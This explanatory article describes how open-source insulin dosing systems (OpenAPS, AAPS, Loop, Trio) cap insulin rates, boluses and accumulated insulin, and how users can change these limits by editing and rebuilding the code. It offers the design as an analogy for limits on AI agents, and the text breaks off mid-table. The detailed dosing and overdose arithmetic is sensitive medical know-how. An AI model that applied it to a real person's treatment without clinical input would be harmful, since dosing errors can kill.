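# Hard dose limits in open-source insulin systems, how users changed them, and what this shows about overseeing AI agents

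## Insulin, glucose sensors and the open-source dosing projects

Type 1 diabetes is an autoimmune disease in which the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells. People with the disease have to take insulin every day for life. Many now wear a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor under the skin that sends out a reading about every five minutes, and an insulin pump, which delivers insulin under the skin through a thin tube. An automated insulin delivery (AID) system connects the two with software that reads the sensor and adjusts the pump. Companies have sold such systems since 2016. By then people with diabetes had already built their own and published the code for anyone to use, and many people still use these open-source systems.

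Open-source insulin systems are relevant to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by itself, because the basic arrangement is the same. A program acts on the world unattended, often while its owner is asleep. Fixed limits restrict what it can do, whatever it calculates, but the owner can change them.

### Why a dose is hard to correct

Manufacturers call the insulin in these pumps fast-acting, but it is fast only compared with other insulins. It takes over an hour to reach its peak effect, according to the reference design of OpenAPS, the oldest of the open-source projects, and it keeps lowering glucose for several hours after that. Stopping the pump helps, but nobody can remove the insulin already under the skin, which keeps working. If a faulty reading leads to a dose at eight o'clock, that dose is still lowering glucose at ten, even if everyone can see by then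 that the reading was wrong.

Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood glucose. A mild episode makes a person shaky and confused, a severe one causes seizures and loss of consciousness, and a large enough overdose can kill within hours. *Transformations in Diabetes Care*, a 2026 article on the patient movement behind these systems, describes dozens of potentially life-and-death treatment decisions every day, each carrying the risk of taking too much insulin.

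Low blood glucose is treated with sugar. Juice or glucose tablets start to raise glucose within minutes, and people with type 1 diabetes keep them at hand. But someone has to notice the low, and the person has to be able to swallow. The clinical definition of severe hypoglycaemia depends on whether the person can treat it without help. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, count an episode as severe when altered consciousness, seizures or physical impairment leave the person needing someone else's help, which may include a dose of glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Some experimental systems pump glucagon as well as insulin. The open-source ones pump only insulin, so their software cannot raise glucose directly and can respond to a low only by withholding insulin and waiting.

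Withholding insulin can also kill, because without it the blood turns acidic, a condition called ketoacidosis. Years of high glucose damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. A system that hardly ever dosed would therefore be unsafe, and a dose limit can do harm if it is too low.

### The arithmetic of a dose

Open-source dosing software uses the same numbers that people with pumps already work with. The basal rate is the steady background flow of insulin, in units per hour (U/h), which covers the glucose that the liver releases day and night. A bolus is a single dose that the pump gives at once, usually for a meal or to bring down high glucose. The carb ratio, which sets the size of a meal bolus, is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. At a ratio of 10, a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate needs 6 units. The insulin sensitivity factor (ISF), which sets the size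 of a correction bolus, is how far one unit lowers glucose, in milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). Insulin on board (IOB) is the insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not finished acting.

With the last two of these, and a sensor reading, one can work out where glucose is heading:

expected glucose = current glucose − (ISF × IOB)

Suppose the sensor reads 180 mg/dL, the top of the usual target range of 70 to 180, and the person has an ISF of 40 and 2 units on board. Their glucose should fall to 180 − (40 × 2) = 100, a good level, so no further insulin is due. Someone who looked only at the 180 and took 2 more units would be expected to fall to 180 − (40 × 4) = 20 mg/dL, a level at which people lose consciousness and may die. The prediction will also be wrong if the numbers in the formula are wrong. If the true ISF that night is 80 and not 40, the original 2 units are enough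 to bring the person to 20, while the software would still predict 100.

Most pumps count only boluses when they report insulin on board (IOB). OpenAPS also counts the basal flow, as the difference between what the pump has delivered and what it would have delivered on its normal schedule. IOB can therefore be negative. After an hour with the flow shut off, for example, the body has less insulin than it would have had on the normal schedule.

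### The five-minute cycle

The controller is the part of an AID system that calculates each dose. In OpenAPS, the controller fetches the latest sensor reading every five minutes. It also queries the pump for its settings, current rate and recent doses. From these it computes the insulin on board and the expected glucose, which it compares with the user's target. If a change is needed, it sends the pump a command, waits for an acknowledgement, and then queries the pump again to confirm that the change took effect.

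The basic command is a temporary basal rate, which replaces the scheduled rate for a set time, typically 30 minutes. Suppose expected glucose is 140, the target is 100 and the ISF is 40, so the person is one unit short. Delivering one extra unit over half an hour takes an extra 2 U/h, so if the scheduled rate is 1 U/h, the controller sets a temporary rate of 3 U/h. Five minutes later, the controller repeats the calculation with a new reading and may extend, replace or cancel the temporary rate. If it cancels the rate then, the pump has delivered only a sixth of the extra unit. If expected glucose is below the target, the controller uses the same method to set a temporary rate below the scheduled one, down to zero if necessary.

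The expected figure does not account for food. To correct for this, OpenAPS calculates how fast glucose should be changing from insulin alone and compares that with how fast it has changed over the last 15 minutes. It includes any difference in the prediction, assuming the trend will continue for another 15 to 30 minutes. The developers describe this as a simple assumption that has worked well. The comparison lets the controller respond to a meal that nobody has entered, but only once glucose has begun to rise.

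In most AID systems, commercial or not, the user still enters the carbohydrates in each meal and gives a bolus for it. Engineers call this a hybrid closed loop. Newer versions of the OpenAPS algorithm can also give a super micro bolus (SMB), a small automatic bolus, as often as every five minutes. Some users have tuned their settings so that they no longer need to announce meals. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) report in *Fully closed-loop systems* that no commercial system is cleared for use without meal announcements, so the OpenAPS algorithm is the only one people can use this way outside a trial. For these users, the controller gives nearly all of the day's insulin without anyone choosing the dose.

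### From OpenAPS to Trio

The projects grew out of a security flaw in a Medtronic insulin pump. *Open-source automated insulin delivery* (Braune, Lal and colleagues, 2021), a consensus statement for clinicians, describes how a speaker at a 2011 security conference showed that the pump could be sent commands from outside. Meanwhile, patients and parents who were tired of waiting for manufacturers gathered under the hashtag #WeAreNotWaiting. Their Nightscout project put glucose sensor readings online. Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand used Nightscout's software to build a remote monitor that also gave dosing advice. Ben West wrote code that could read a Medtronic pump's history and send it dosing commands, which made it possible to carry out that advice automatically. OpenAPS's own project history dates this first closed loop to autumn 2013, while Diabetes Canada dates the availability of self-built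 systems from 2014. Lewis and Leibrand launched OpenAPS in early 2015 as a design that others could copy, initially for use overnight and between meals.

Two more projects followed within the year, and both moved the controller to a phone. All three were in use before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial system in 2016. These are the projects whose limits matter here:

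| Project | Runs on | Dosing algorithm | In use from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAPS | a small computer with a radio | oref0, later oref1 | early 2015 |
| AndroidAPS, now AAPS | Android phone | OpenAPS's | 2015 |
| Loop | iPhone | its own | 2015 |
| iAPS | iPhone | OpenAPS's | 2021 or earlier, as FreeAPS X |
| Trio | iPhone | OpenAPS's, adapted | August 2024 |

Unlike the other projects, Loop uses model predictive control, a standard family of methods in control engineering that choose a dose by running a model of glucose forward in time. The OpenAPS algorithm is a set of rules of thumb. It makes several glucose predictions under different assumptions and adjusts insulin delivery so that the lowest prediction is still within the target range. The FDA has cleared Tidepool Loop, a version derived from Loop.

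The last two rows of the table have a common origin. A developer named Ivan Valkou brought the OpenAPS algorithm to the iPhone as FreeAPS X. Other developers forked it, meaning they copied the code and developed it separately, and renamed it iAPS. After version 3.0.0 of iAPS, a group of contributors left because of "differing views on development, open source, and peer review", according to Trio's code page, and forked the code again to create Trio. The first official release came in August 2024. According to the announcement, which the volunteer support group Loop and Learn (2024) reprinted, other developers had reviewed every change, and the release had better default settings and an improved structure of safety guardrails. A disagreement over how to check changes to dosing software therefore left users with two apps to choose from.

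The number of people who use these systems is known only roughly. The firmest figure is a minimum of 3,262, the number who had reported themselves as users on an OpenAPS form by March 2024. The form clearly misses most users, since a study of Loop covered by medwireNews found that at least 9,000 people had ever used that app alone. Braune and colleagues estimated that all the systems together had over 10,000 users in 2021. *The Clinician's Guide to Understanding Open-Source AID Systems* (Downs, 2025) gives the most recent figure, "tens of thousands globally", which is probably the right order of magnitude, though it doesn't explain where the figure comes from. A better count would be hard to get because people compile the software themselves, which leaves no sales records.

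### Building from source

None of the open-source apps has approval as a medical device, so the volunteers publish source code and instructions rather than a finished app, and each user builds their own. Loop's code page calls the software "an app template for building an automated insulin delivery system" and warns that it is highly experimental. Anyone who uses the OpenAPS documentation agrees to release the contributors from liability and to take full responsibility for the outcome.

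Building the app mostly involves following steps, and users don't need to know how to program. To build Trio on a Mac, the user types one command to copy the code onto the computer, a second to write their Apple developer number into a settings file, and a third to open the project in Xcode, Apple's programming tool, which compiles the code and puts the app on the phone. The user can also do all of this through a web browser. AAPS needs Android Studio, Google's equivalent of Xcode. *Open Source AID Systems Comparisons and Basic Set Up*, a guide from ADCES, the American diabetes educators' association, says the instructions "read like a recipe" but adds that many people feel overwhelmed at this stage.

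Because the software is distributed this way, users can change any limit in it. A hard limit is a ceiling in the program code that no setting in the app can exceed. It is written as a number, or a line or two of logic, in a text file on the user's own computer. The user can open the file, change the number and rebuild the app, which then enforces the new limit. Users need nobody's permission to make such a source edit. The developers cannot block it, and they will not hear of it unless the user mentions it.

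Changing the code is also fairly ordinary. Loop and Learn offers a script that applies ready-made customisations to Loop, and explains in its newsletter how to fix a build that fails after one. In the same issue, it asks users who customise their copies to avoid accidentally submitting the changes to the main project, because the developers have to remove them. Most such changes are unrelated to dosing, but the steps for altering a maximum dose are the same as those for altering a display.

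Whoever builds the app can edit it, and that is not always the person wearing the pump. Parents build it for their children, and some people pay a company or ask an experienced friend to build it. In Hejla and colleagues' study, a Vancouver clinic, BC Diabetes, built and supported the systems for all 143 young people in the open-source group. Lal and colleagues describe researchers using a locked version of AAPS so that every participant in a trial had the same software. Updates are not automatic, as *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* points out. If the developers tighten a limit, the change therefore applies only to those who choose to build the new version.

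Users compile the controller, but the pump is a commercial device that runs the manufacturer's software, which they do not rebuild. According to OpenAPS's reference design, pumps have their own maximum temporary basal rate and do not carry out a command that exceeds it. If a user deletes every limit in the app, the pump's limit still applies until they raise it in the pump's settings.

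## Choosing what to limit by asking what the worst malfunction would do

The designer of an insulin controller could limit the size of each dose, the time between doses, the rate of flow or the total over a day. The OpenAPS developers chose by considering the worst their software could do. Their first algorithm, oref0, was new and untested, so they wanted it to be safe even if the connection to the pump failed or a bug left the software, in the words of OpenAPS's reference design, "repeatedly issuing the same command over and over".

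### A bug that repeats one command

Suppose someone needs one extra unit of insulin, and the controller orders it as a bolus. If a bug repeated that order every five minutes, the pump would deliver 12 units in an hour and 96 in an eight-hour night. Pumps cap the size of a single bolus, but OpenAPS points out that they generally have no effective limit on how often one may be given. A lower cap on bolus size would slow the overdose but not stop it, because the pump would still allow each smaller bolus.

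Now suppose the controller orders the same unit as a temporary basal rate of 3 U/h for 30 minutes, instead of the scheduled 1 U/h. If it sends the order again five minutes later, the new order replaces the first, so the pump stays at 3 U/h and runs five minutes longer. The rate would still be 3 U/h if the order arrived a thousand times in a minute.

insulin from a repeated bolus = size of the bolus × number of commands

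insulin from a repeated temporary rate = rate × time

The second line doesn't include the number of commands. Programmers call a command idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as carrying it out once, and setting a temporary basal rate comes close. The first constraint on oref0 was therefore that it could only set temporary basal rates and could not give boluses.

Temporary rates also end by themselves. If the controller crashes just after sending the command, the pump delivers the one extra unit over the half hour and then goes back to its schedule. OpenAPS chooses each rate so that this would be safe even if neither the controller nor the user did anything more.

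### A rate that sugar can offset

A repeating bug can still keep the pump at the raised rate for as long as the bug lasts. The second constraint is therefore that oref0 must be unable to give insulin faster than fast-acting carbohydrate can easily counteract. In the example, the pump is giving 2 U/h more than scheduled, so a person with a carb ratio of 10 grams per unit would need 20 grams of carbohydrate an hour to offset it, roughly a glass of juice. The pump also has its own maximum rate, usually higher than the controller's limit, as a backstop if that limit fails.

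OpenAPS concludes that, even in the worst malfunction, the patient can prevent any harm by eating, as people with diabetes already have to do every day or two. This is true for someone who is awake, but the first OpenAPS users ran the system mainly overnight, and over eight hours the same fault would deliver 16 extra units. With an ISF of 40, the 2 extra units from the first hour would lower a sleeper's glucose from 120 mg/dL to 40 once they took full effect. The rate limit gives people perhaps an hour or two to respond. To make a response more likely, the developers had the controller upload glucose and pump data whenever it had an internet connection, so that family members could watch from elsewhere.

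The sugar test also covers only errors that deliver too much insulin. A bug that kept setting the rate to zero would leave the person without insulin, and eating would make matters worse. None of the constraints prevents this, but it is less urgent than an overdose because ketoacidosis takes hours to develop and the user can give a bolus by hand.

A bug motivated the constraints, but OpenAPS reports that they also make the system very robust to wrong pump settings and bad sensor data. A pump that won't go above 3 U/h is equally protective whether the controller commands 10 U/h because of a coding error or because the user mistyped their insulin sensitivity factor.

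### When the controller holds back

The third constraint concerns insulin the user gives. If a person at 120 mg/dL boluses 6 units for a 60-gram meal, the formula for expected glucose, which leaves out food, gives 120 − (40 × 6) = −120. A controller that acted on that figure would shut off basal insulin just as the food began to raise the person's glucose.

oref0 instead defers to the user. After a bolus it mostly leaves the basal rate alone, a feature that the developers called bolus snooze. It counts the bolus separately from other insulin, treats it as wearing off in half the usual time, and avoids lowering the basal rate on account of it. The controller steps in sooner if glucose falls faster than expected, rises more than expected or drops below a low threshold. The drawback is that a user who has taken too much gets less help at first.

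The controller also returns the pump to the scheduled basal rate when its calculation may be unreliable because information is missing or contradictory. OpenAPS gives the example of a prediction that glucose will end up low while the sensor shows it rising. In that case, the controller cancels any temporary rate and waits to see which way glucose goes. A copy of the dosing code from August 2017, posted by tmecklem as *Determine Basal*, treats a sensor value below 39 mg/dL as a sign that the sensor is calibrating or in an unknown state. If the pump is running at a raised rate, the controller then sets it back to normal.

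The scheduled rate is a good fallback because the person already used it before they had a controller. Switching the pump off instead would be dangerous because it would leave them without insulin.

The exception is when glucose is low. Below a threshold, by default 30 mg/dL under the target range, the controller sets the insulin rate to zero for 30 minutes and keeps renewing that setting until glucose starts to rise. Commercial pumps already had a similar feature, called low glucose suspend.

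### Why oref1 went back to boluses

A limit that keeps insulin delivery slow enough for a person to offset by eating sugar also makes it too slow to cover a meal. To deliver half a unit in five minutes, a pump would have to run at 6 U/h, far above what oref0 would allow most people. The developers first tried to work within the limit. One design, *Proposed oref0 Meal Assist algorithm*, describes a user who eats 40 grams of carbohydrate and needs 4 units of insulin, at a ratio of 10 grams per unit, but boluses only 3. The controller could then raise the basal rate to deliver up to one more unit over half an hour. The user still had to enter the carbohydrates and give most of the insulin.

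oref1, which reached the main OpenAPS release in July 2017, gave up the first constraint. It could give super micro boluses (SMBs), so the user received at once what a temporary rate would have delivered gradually, as Diabettech's *oref1*, a post on a blog by a user of these systems, explains. The developers now needed some other protection against repeated doses. They built it from three parts.

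The first is a zero basal rate. Diabettech's *Understanding SMB and oref1* compares the two algorithms for a person who needs one extra unit and has a scheduled rate of 1 U/h. oref0 would add 2 U/h for 30 minutes. oref1 might give boluses of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 units, five minutes apart, and set the basal rate to zero for an hour. The whole unit is in after 15 minutes, when the temporary rate would have delivered half. If the person then stops eating, the hour at zero withholds one unit of basal insulin, which cancels the unit given early. The general rule is:

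hours at zero = insulin that would be left over if digestion stopped now ÷ scheduled basal rate

In the 2017 code, the controller rounds this to the nearest half hour and sets no more than two hours at a time. It sends the zero rate first, confirms that the pump is running it for the right duration, and only then gives the bolus. If the connection then fails, the pump is already withholding insulin.

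Under oref0, a dose was considered safe if the user could offset it with sugar. Under oref1, the controller should never give more insulin than it can offset by withholding basal insulin. This test is better in one respect, because it still works when the user is asleep. But withholding basal insulin offsets the total amount without matching the timing. A bolus starts to act before the reduction in basal insulin takes effect, so glucose can dip before it recovers. OpenAPS therefore claims good protection against hypoglycaemia, and very strong protection only against severe hypoglycaemia.

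### Checks before each dose

The second part is a set of checks that the controller knows about all the insulin the pump has delivered. Before each SMB it goes through these steps:

1. It reads how much insulin is left in the pump's reservoir.
2. It downloads the pump's full treatment history.
3. It calculates the dose, and records the reservoir level at which that dose would be valid.
4. Immediately before dosing, it checks that the pump is not already giving a bolus and reads the reservoir again.

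If the second reading of the reservoir is lower than expected, someone or something has given insulin since the first reading, so the calculation is out of date. This check stops a controller from acting twice on one recommendation. The code also attaches a delivery time to each dose and requires more than three minutes since the last bolus, a limit on frequency that the pumps themselves lack. AAPS has a similar minimum interval, three minutes by default, which users can change.

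Third, each SMB delivers only a fraction of the insulin the controller calculates is needed. Five minutes later, the controller recalculates the rest using a new reading and an updated history. If nothing else changes, the amount remaining after *n* doses is (1 − fraction)ⁿ of the original. If each dose is one third of the remaining amount, the person has received about 70% of the original after three doses. If each dose is half, they have received 88%.

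OpenAPS's reference design gives the fraction as one third, while AAPS gives it as half. The developers raised it, but the reference design, last updated in September 2021, kept the old number. The August 2017 code has one third, and so does an edition of OpenAPS's *oref1 (super advanced features)* written after version 0.6.0 came out that November. A later edition has half. The exact release that changed the fraction is uncertain, because the release notes for 0.6.0 do not mention a change and documentation can lag behind code. Half is also the default in iAPS, but iAPS's *OpenAPS SMB Settings* describes the fraction as a "safety limiter" that users can raise or lower.

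### Two controllers on one pump

Some OpenAPS users run more than one controller, or "rig", with the same pump. Suppose two rigs calculate at the same moment that the person needs 0.6 units. Usually one rig acts slightly earlier, and the other finds that the pump is already giving a bolus, or that the reservoir is lower than it should be, and stops. But there is a short gap between a rig's last check and the pump's response to its command. If both rigs check within that gap, neither finds a problem and both dose.

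If each rig gives one third of the 0.6 units the person needs, the two doses of 0.2 units total 0.4, which is still less than the full amount. At the next cycle, both rigs read both doses from the pump's history. The zero basal rates cause no problem because the second replaces the first. If each rig had given the full amount, the person would have received 1.2 units, twice what they needed.

With a fraction of one half, each rig gives 0.3 units, for a total of exactly 0.6. The person gets the full calculated amount at once, with nothing held back in case the calculation was too high. A third rig would push the total above that amount. Loop can also give automatic boluses if the user chooses that option, and each is 40% of the recommended amount, according to Loop's *Bolus Recommendations*. The table applies the same arithmetic to all of these cases, ignoring the other caps on dose size.

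| Fraction per dose | Used in | Two controllers at once | Three at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | early oref1 | 67% of the need | 100% |
| 40% | Loop's automatic bolus | 80% | 120% |
| one half | later oref1, AAPS, iAPS by default | 100% | 150% |

The developers also tried to make such collisions rarer. Dana Lewis (2017) listed changes for testing ahead of version 0.6.0, including a random wait before the reservoir check to make two rigs less likely to check at the same instant. Another change made the rig wait for each SMB to finish and then download the history again. OpenAPS told users to update every rig to a version that recognised SMBs before enabling SMBs on any of them, presumably because an older rig might cancel the zero rate that the boluses depend on.

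The user can also give insulin for a need the controller is already treating, and no fraction limits the user's dose. OpenAPS can send an alert when SMBs reach their maximum size, showing the total insulin it calculates the person needs. The documentation warns users not to bolus that amount, because the controller is already giving part of it. In Diabettech's *The latest updates to #OpenAPS try to make life easier once again*, the blogger admits taking unnecessary insulin in response to such alerts and blames this for several low evening readings.

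### What the developers gave up

oref0's protection against repeated doses depended on one fact about pumps, that a new temporary rate replaces the old one. Anyone could confirm it in a few minutes with a pump on a table, and no later change to the controller's code could make it false. oref1's protection depends on the reservoir reading, the history, the bolus status, the clock and the arithmetic that joins them. Even a difference of more than 60 seconds between the clocks of the rig and the pump stops SMBs from working properly.

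Some of these parts did go wrong. In version 0.5.1, the first working release with oref1, the controller read the wrong history file and stopped counting each dose two hours after the pump delivered it. OpenAPS's *Releases* describes the effect as small: the controller was slightly less likely to cut insulin when glucose ran low two to three hours after a meal, and it sometimes stopped giving SMBs early. But the scheme depends on counting all recent insulin, which this version failed to do. Comparing reservoir levels would not have exposed the error, because the pump delivered the right amounts and the controller added them up wrongly afterward. Version 0.5.3 corrected the handling of boluses given close together and added a rule against SMBs when glucose is below the low threshold.

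Automatic boluses also created a problem that oref0 never had. If the controller sent an SMB while the user had the pump's bolus menu open, the pump could show an error and reset. According to Lewis's release notes for *oref0 0.6.0*, the developers made the controller press the pump's escape key three times before each SMB and disabled SMBs for a time after the user had used that menu. Users could restore the old behaviour with a hidden setting.

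The checks overlap, so one failure need not cause an overdose. When two rigs both pass the reservoir check, the fraction still limits the total. But if a bug bypassed the checks and sent boluses in a loop, the pump would still have no effective limit on their frequency. The checks make a lethal overdose much less likely, whereas oref0 had no command that could deliver one in minutes. In exchange, users got insulin fast enough for meals and a way to offset an excess without waking up to eat. This helped people who struggled with mealtime doses a lot, and the developers believed that oref1 had proved at least as safe in use.

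They were cautious at first. Early oref1 gave SMBs only for some hours after a meal and then went back to oref0's behaviour, so the older guarantee still held for most of the night. Version 0.6.0 added an option, off by default, to keep SMBs on all the time. The same version removed bolus snooze, the mechanism behind the third constraint, because giving up the first constraint had made it unworkable. Lewis explained that, with the controller now giving its own boluses, the software could no longer separate the user's insulin from automatic insulin in the way bolus snooze required.

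A different design could have kept a firm limit on repeated boluses. Diabettech's *Managing a bolus based TBR model safely* proposed one for pumps that accept remote commands for boluses but possibly not for temporary rates. The blogger, who also feared an endless loop, suggested splitting the software into a part that would calculate the boluses and a gateway that would be the only part able to reach the pump. The gateway would refuse any bolus that was too large, came less than about five minutes after the last, or took the total insulin on board too high. On any violation, it would cut off access to the pump and sound an alarm.

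With a maximum of 0.5 units per bolus, such a gateway would let through at most 6 U/h, however many commands the other part sent. That is faster than oref0 would normally allow, and at a carb ratio of 10 it would take 60 grams of sugar an hour to offset. The limit on total insulin would normally stop it well before an hour had passed. The gateway would still be software on the user's own device and could have its own bugs, but it would consist of a few simple comparisons that a reviewer could check without understanding how the controller calculates a dose.

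## Setting the numbers: maximum rates, maximum doses and maximum accumulated insulin

Like every controller, Diabettech's gateway would need numerical limits, such as the largest bolus to let through and the most insulin to allow on board. No single set of limits suits everyone, because a dose that an insulin-resistant adult takes with lunch could kill a small child. The open-source projects therefore calculate most of their limits from the user's settings. These relative limits restrict how fast insulin flows, how large a single dose can be and how much insulin can be active in the body at once.

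One example person will show what each limit allows:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Highest scheduled basal rate | 1.0 U/h |
| Current scheduled basal rate | 0.6 U/h |
| Pump's maximum basal rate | 6 U/h |
| Insulin sensitivity factor (ISF) | 50 mg/dL per unit |
| Carb ratio | 10 grams per unit |
| Average meal bolus | 5 units |

This person is an adult who is asleep, with no meal insulin left on board.

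### The maximum rate

OpenAPS caps the temporary basal rate at the lowest of three values:

maximum rate = lowest of (pump's maximum, 3 × highest scheduled rate, 4 × current scheduled rate)

For the example person, these are 6, 3.0 and 2.4 U/h, so the controller can run the pump at no more than 2.4 U/h, which is 1.8 U/h above the scheduled rate. If an error holds the pump there for 30 minutes, the person receives 0.9 extra units of insulin. This will lower their glucose by 45 mg/dL, which 9 grams of sugar, or about two glucose tablets, would offset.

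Over three hours, the same error adds 5.4 units of insulin, although the rate never exceeds its limit. That is enough to lower glucose by 270 mg/dL, more than twice the starting level of someone at 120 mg/dL, and offsetting it would take 54 grams of sugar. A maximum rate limits only the harm per hour, so the system also needs a limit on how much insulin can build up.

The limit based on the current rate matters when the body needs little insulin. Suppose someone's scheduled rate peaks at 1.0 U/h and drops to 0.3 U/h at 3 a.m. At that hour, three times the highest rate would allow 3.0 U/h, ten times what they need, while four times the current rate allows 1.2 U/h. The limit based on the current rate is stricter whenever that rate is below three quarters of the highest.

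A relative limit also suits people of different sizes better than a fixed one. Someone who needs twice as much insulin as the example person will typically have basal rates twice as high and a carb ratio half as large. Their limit also doubles, to 4.8 U/h, which is 3.6 U/h above schedule. At 5 grams per unit, they would need 18 grams of sugar an hour to offset the extra insulin, the same amount as the example person.

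OpenAPS ties the multiples to its sugar test but gives no calculation that leads to 3 or 4. Others use similar figures as rules of thumb. Experienced Loop users typically set their maximum at no more than 3 to 4 times their average basal rate. *Basal Limit Feature*, from the pump maker Tandem, suggests 2.5 times the highest programmed rate for customers who want to use the pump's full range of temporary rates.

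### The maximum single dose

Users set a maximum bolus in the app. iAPS's *Pump Settings* recommends the largest bolus that the person gives for a meal. The limit has to leave room for a big dinner, which makes it far too loose for a controller that can dose every five minutes. AAPS therefore has a separate rule for super micro boluses (SMBs). Each can be no larger than the lowest of these:

- the insulin that the current basal rate would deliver in 30 minutes
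- half the insulin that the controller calculates the person needs
- the room left under max IOB, the limit on insulin on board

For the example person, 30 minutes of basal insulin is 0.3 units. If the controller calculates that they need 0.4 units, it gives half of that, 0.2. If it calculates 5 units, it gives 0.3 and would take more than an hour to deliver the rest. A run of identical SMBs in the history usually means this cap is determining the dose.

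Measuring the cap in minutes of basal insulin fits the idea behind oref1, that the controller should be able to offset the insulin it gives by withholding basal insulin later. An SMB worth 30 minutes of basal insulin takes 30 minutes at a zero rate to offset. AAPS suggests that experienced users raise the cap in 15-minute steps and recommends stopping at 90 minutes, because beyond that a zero rate may not be enough when glucose falls. A second setting, with the same default, similarly caps SMBs for meals that nobody has entered. An experimental AAPS feature called Auto ISF can multiply the cap by up to five, but its default factor of 1 leaves the cap unchanged.

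A small cap on each dose still allows a lot of insulin if doses are repeated. Twelve SMBs of 0.3 units in an hour deliver 3.6 units. Even with the basal rate at zero, the example person gets 3.0 U/h more than scheduled, compared with 1.8 U/h more at the maximum temporary rate. Over three hours, the excess reaches 9 units. Offsetting it by withholding basal insulin would take 15 hours, compared with half an hour for a single SMB. The 2.4 U/h limit doesn't prevent this because it applies to temporary rates, not to boluses.

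Loop has no cap based on basal insulin and relies mainly on its 40% share to keep automatic boluses small. According to Loop's *Custom Edits*, versions from 3.4 on can optionally vary the share between 20% and 80% with the glucose level. If the controller wrongly calculated that the example person needed 5 units, Loop would give 2 units immediately at the default 40%, while AAPS would give 0.3. Even if the mistake were gone by the next reading, the insulin already given would lower the Loop user's glucose by 100 mg/dL and the AAPS user's by 15.

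The difference arises because Loop's limit is a share of the calculated dose, so an error that increases the dose also raises the limit. The AAPS cap depends on the basal schedule, which a bad sensor reading doesn't change. But Loop can respond much faster to a meal that really needs 5 units.

Some people also set a low maximum bolus to avoid losing insulin, because they find that a large dose leaks back out along the pump's thin tube under the skin, which users call tunnelling. They might be perfectly safe with more accumulated insulin, but in Loop the maximum bolus also determines the limit on that.

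### The maximum accumulated insulin

OpenAPS introduced max IOB because most pumps leave basal insulin out of their IOB figure. If the controller has added 2 units by raising the basal rate, the pump's bolus calculator doesn't count them. For the example person, at 200 mg/dL with a target of 100, it would recommend 2 more units. That makes 4 units in total, enough to bring their glucose to zero.

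The original max IOB limited this double counting. It restricted how far total insulin on board could exceed the part that came from boluses:

total IOB − bolus IOB ≤ max IOB

OpenAPS set the default max IOB to zero. At that setting, the controller can withhold insulin when it predicts a low and later give back what it withheld, but it cannot add more. If the example person spends an hour at a zero rate, their insulin on board falls to about −0.6 units, and the controller may then raise the rate until insulin on board returns to zero. It won't raise the rate further, however high the glucose. A new user who kept the default therefore had a system that protected against lows but didn't give extra insulin to treat highs. AAPS still offers this setting as a mode called Low Glucose Suspend.

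Advanced Meal Assist (AMA), the older algorithm in AAPS, uses only temporary basal rates and has a default limit of 2 units. The example person would reach that after a little over an hour at the maximum rate.

SMBs changed what the limit counts. AAPS's *Release notes* for version 2.0, from November 2018, explain that max IOB now includes all insulin on board, boluses as well as added basal. If someone with a max IOB of 7 units boluses 8 for a meal, the controller gives no SMBs until insulin on board has dropped below 7. Any useful setting now had to leave room for a meal, and AAPS suggests this as a starting point:

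max IOB = average meal bolus + 3 × highest scheduled basal rate

The example person gets 5 + (3 × 1.0) = 8 units. Trio's *OpenAPS Main Settings* gives an example with an average bolus of 6 units and a highest rate of 2.0 U/h, which comes to 6 + (3 × 2.0) = 12 units. Trio suggests that people who are insulin resistant or struggle with glucose rises after meals can keep increasing the limit.

The new way of counting made the limit tighter after a large meal and looser at night. Just after a 5-unit bolus, the controller can add up to 3 more units for the example person, which is the part of the formula that comes from the basal rate. When they are asleep with no meal insulin on board, the controller can use all 8 units, enough to lower their glucose by 400 mg/dL when they are least likely to notice.

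In fact, a steady error would never reach the limit. With Loop's figures for adult insulin, which acts for six hours and peaks after 75 minutes, a unit stays on board for about two hours on average. At 1.8 U/h above schedule, insulin on board therefore levels off at roughly 4 units, when old insulin wears off as fast as new insulin arrives. With SMBs at 3.0 U/h above schedule, it levels off at about 6 units. A max IOB of 8 units stops neither error, though either would be lethal if it went on all night. The limit helps when insulin builds up faster, as with a large bolus or a loop of repeated SMBs.

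A lower setting would stop the increase earlier, but max IOB doesn't limit the total over a night at any setting above zero. Once insulin on board reaches the limit, the controller can replace whatever wears off. A faulty controller that held the example person at 2 units above schedule would still be giving them about one extra unit an hour. What max IOB does bound is how much insulin is still to act at any moment, and so how bad the situation can be when someone discovers the error and stops the dosing:

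largest remaining fall = max IOB × ISF

sugar needed to offset it = max IOB × carb ratio

With 2 units of accumulated insulin, blood glucose can fall by at most another 100 mg/dL, and 20 grams of sugar would offset that. With 8 units, it can fall by up to 400 mg/dL, which would take 80 grams to offset, unless some of the insulin is covering food.

In many errors, the controller's own arithmetic stops the dosing before max IOB does. If a broken sensor is stuck at 250 and the target is 100, the basic formula calculates that the example person needs 3 units. Once those are on board, expected glucose is 250 − (50 × 3) = 100, and the controller adds nothing until they begin to wear off. Max IOB matters more if a setting in the formula is wrong. With an ISF of 5 entered instead of 50, the formula would give 30 units for the same reading.

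Loop added an accumulation limit of its own in version 3.2.0. Automatic dosing stops once insulin on board reaches a ceiling:

Loop's limit on automatic dosing = 2 × maximum bolus

With a maximum bolus of 8 units, enough for an 80-gram meal, the example person's ceiling in Loop would be 16 units, twice what the AAPS formula gives them. Like AAPS, Loop counts insulin relative to the scheduled basal rate, as Loop's *Algorithm FAQs* explain, so the two figures are comparable. Loop's ceiling does not apply to boluses that the user gives.

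Using one number to set both limits gives users one less setting to get wrong. According to the Loop documentation, this suits most people, but not those who keep their maximum bolus low because of tunnelling. The documentation describes someone who limits each bolus to 5 units but often needs 15 units on board for a meal. Loop would stop them at 10, twice their maximum bolus. The app has no setting to separate the two limits, so this person has to change the factor of 2 in the code.

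### Fixed ceilings for each type of patient

Users can change the settings behind all these limits, and could easily type a wrong number. AAPS has hard limits on what they can enter. They depend on which type of patient the user selects in the app:

| Patient type | Maximum bolus (U) | Maximum basal rate (U/h) | Max IOB with SMBs (U) | Max IOB with AMA (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
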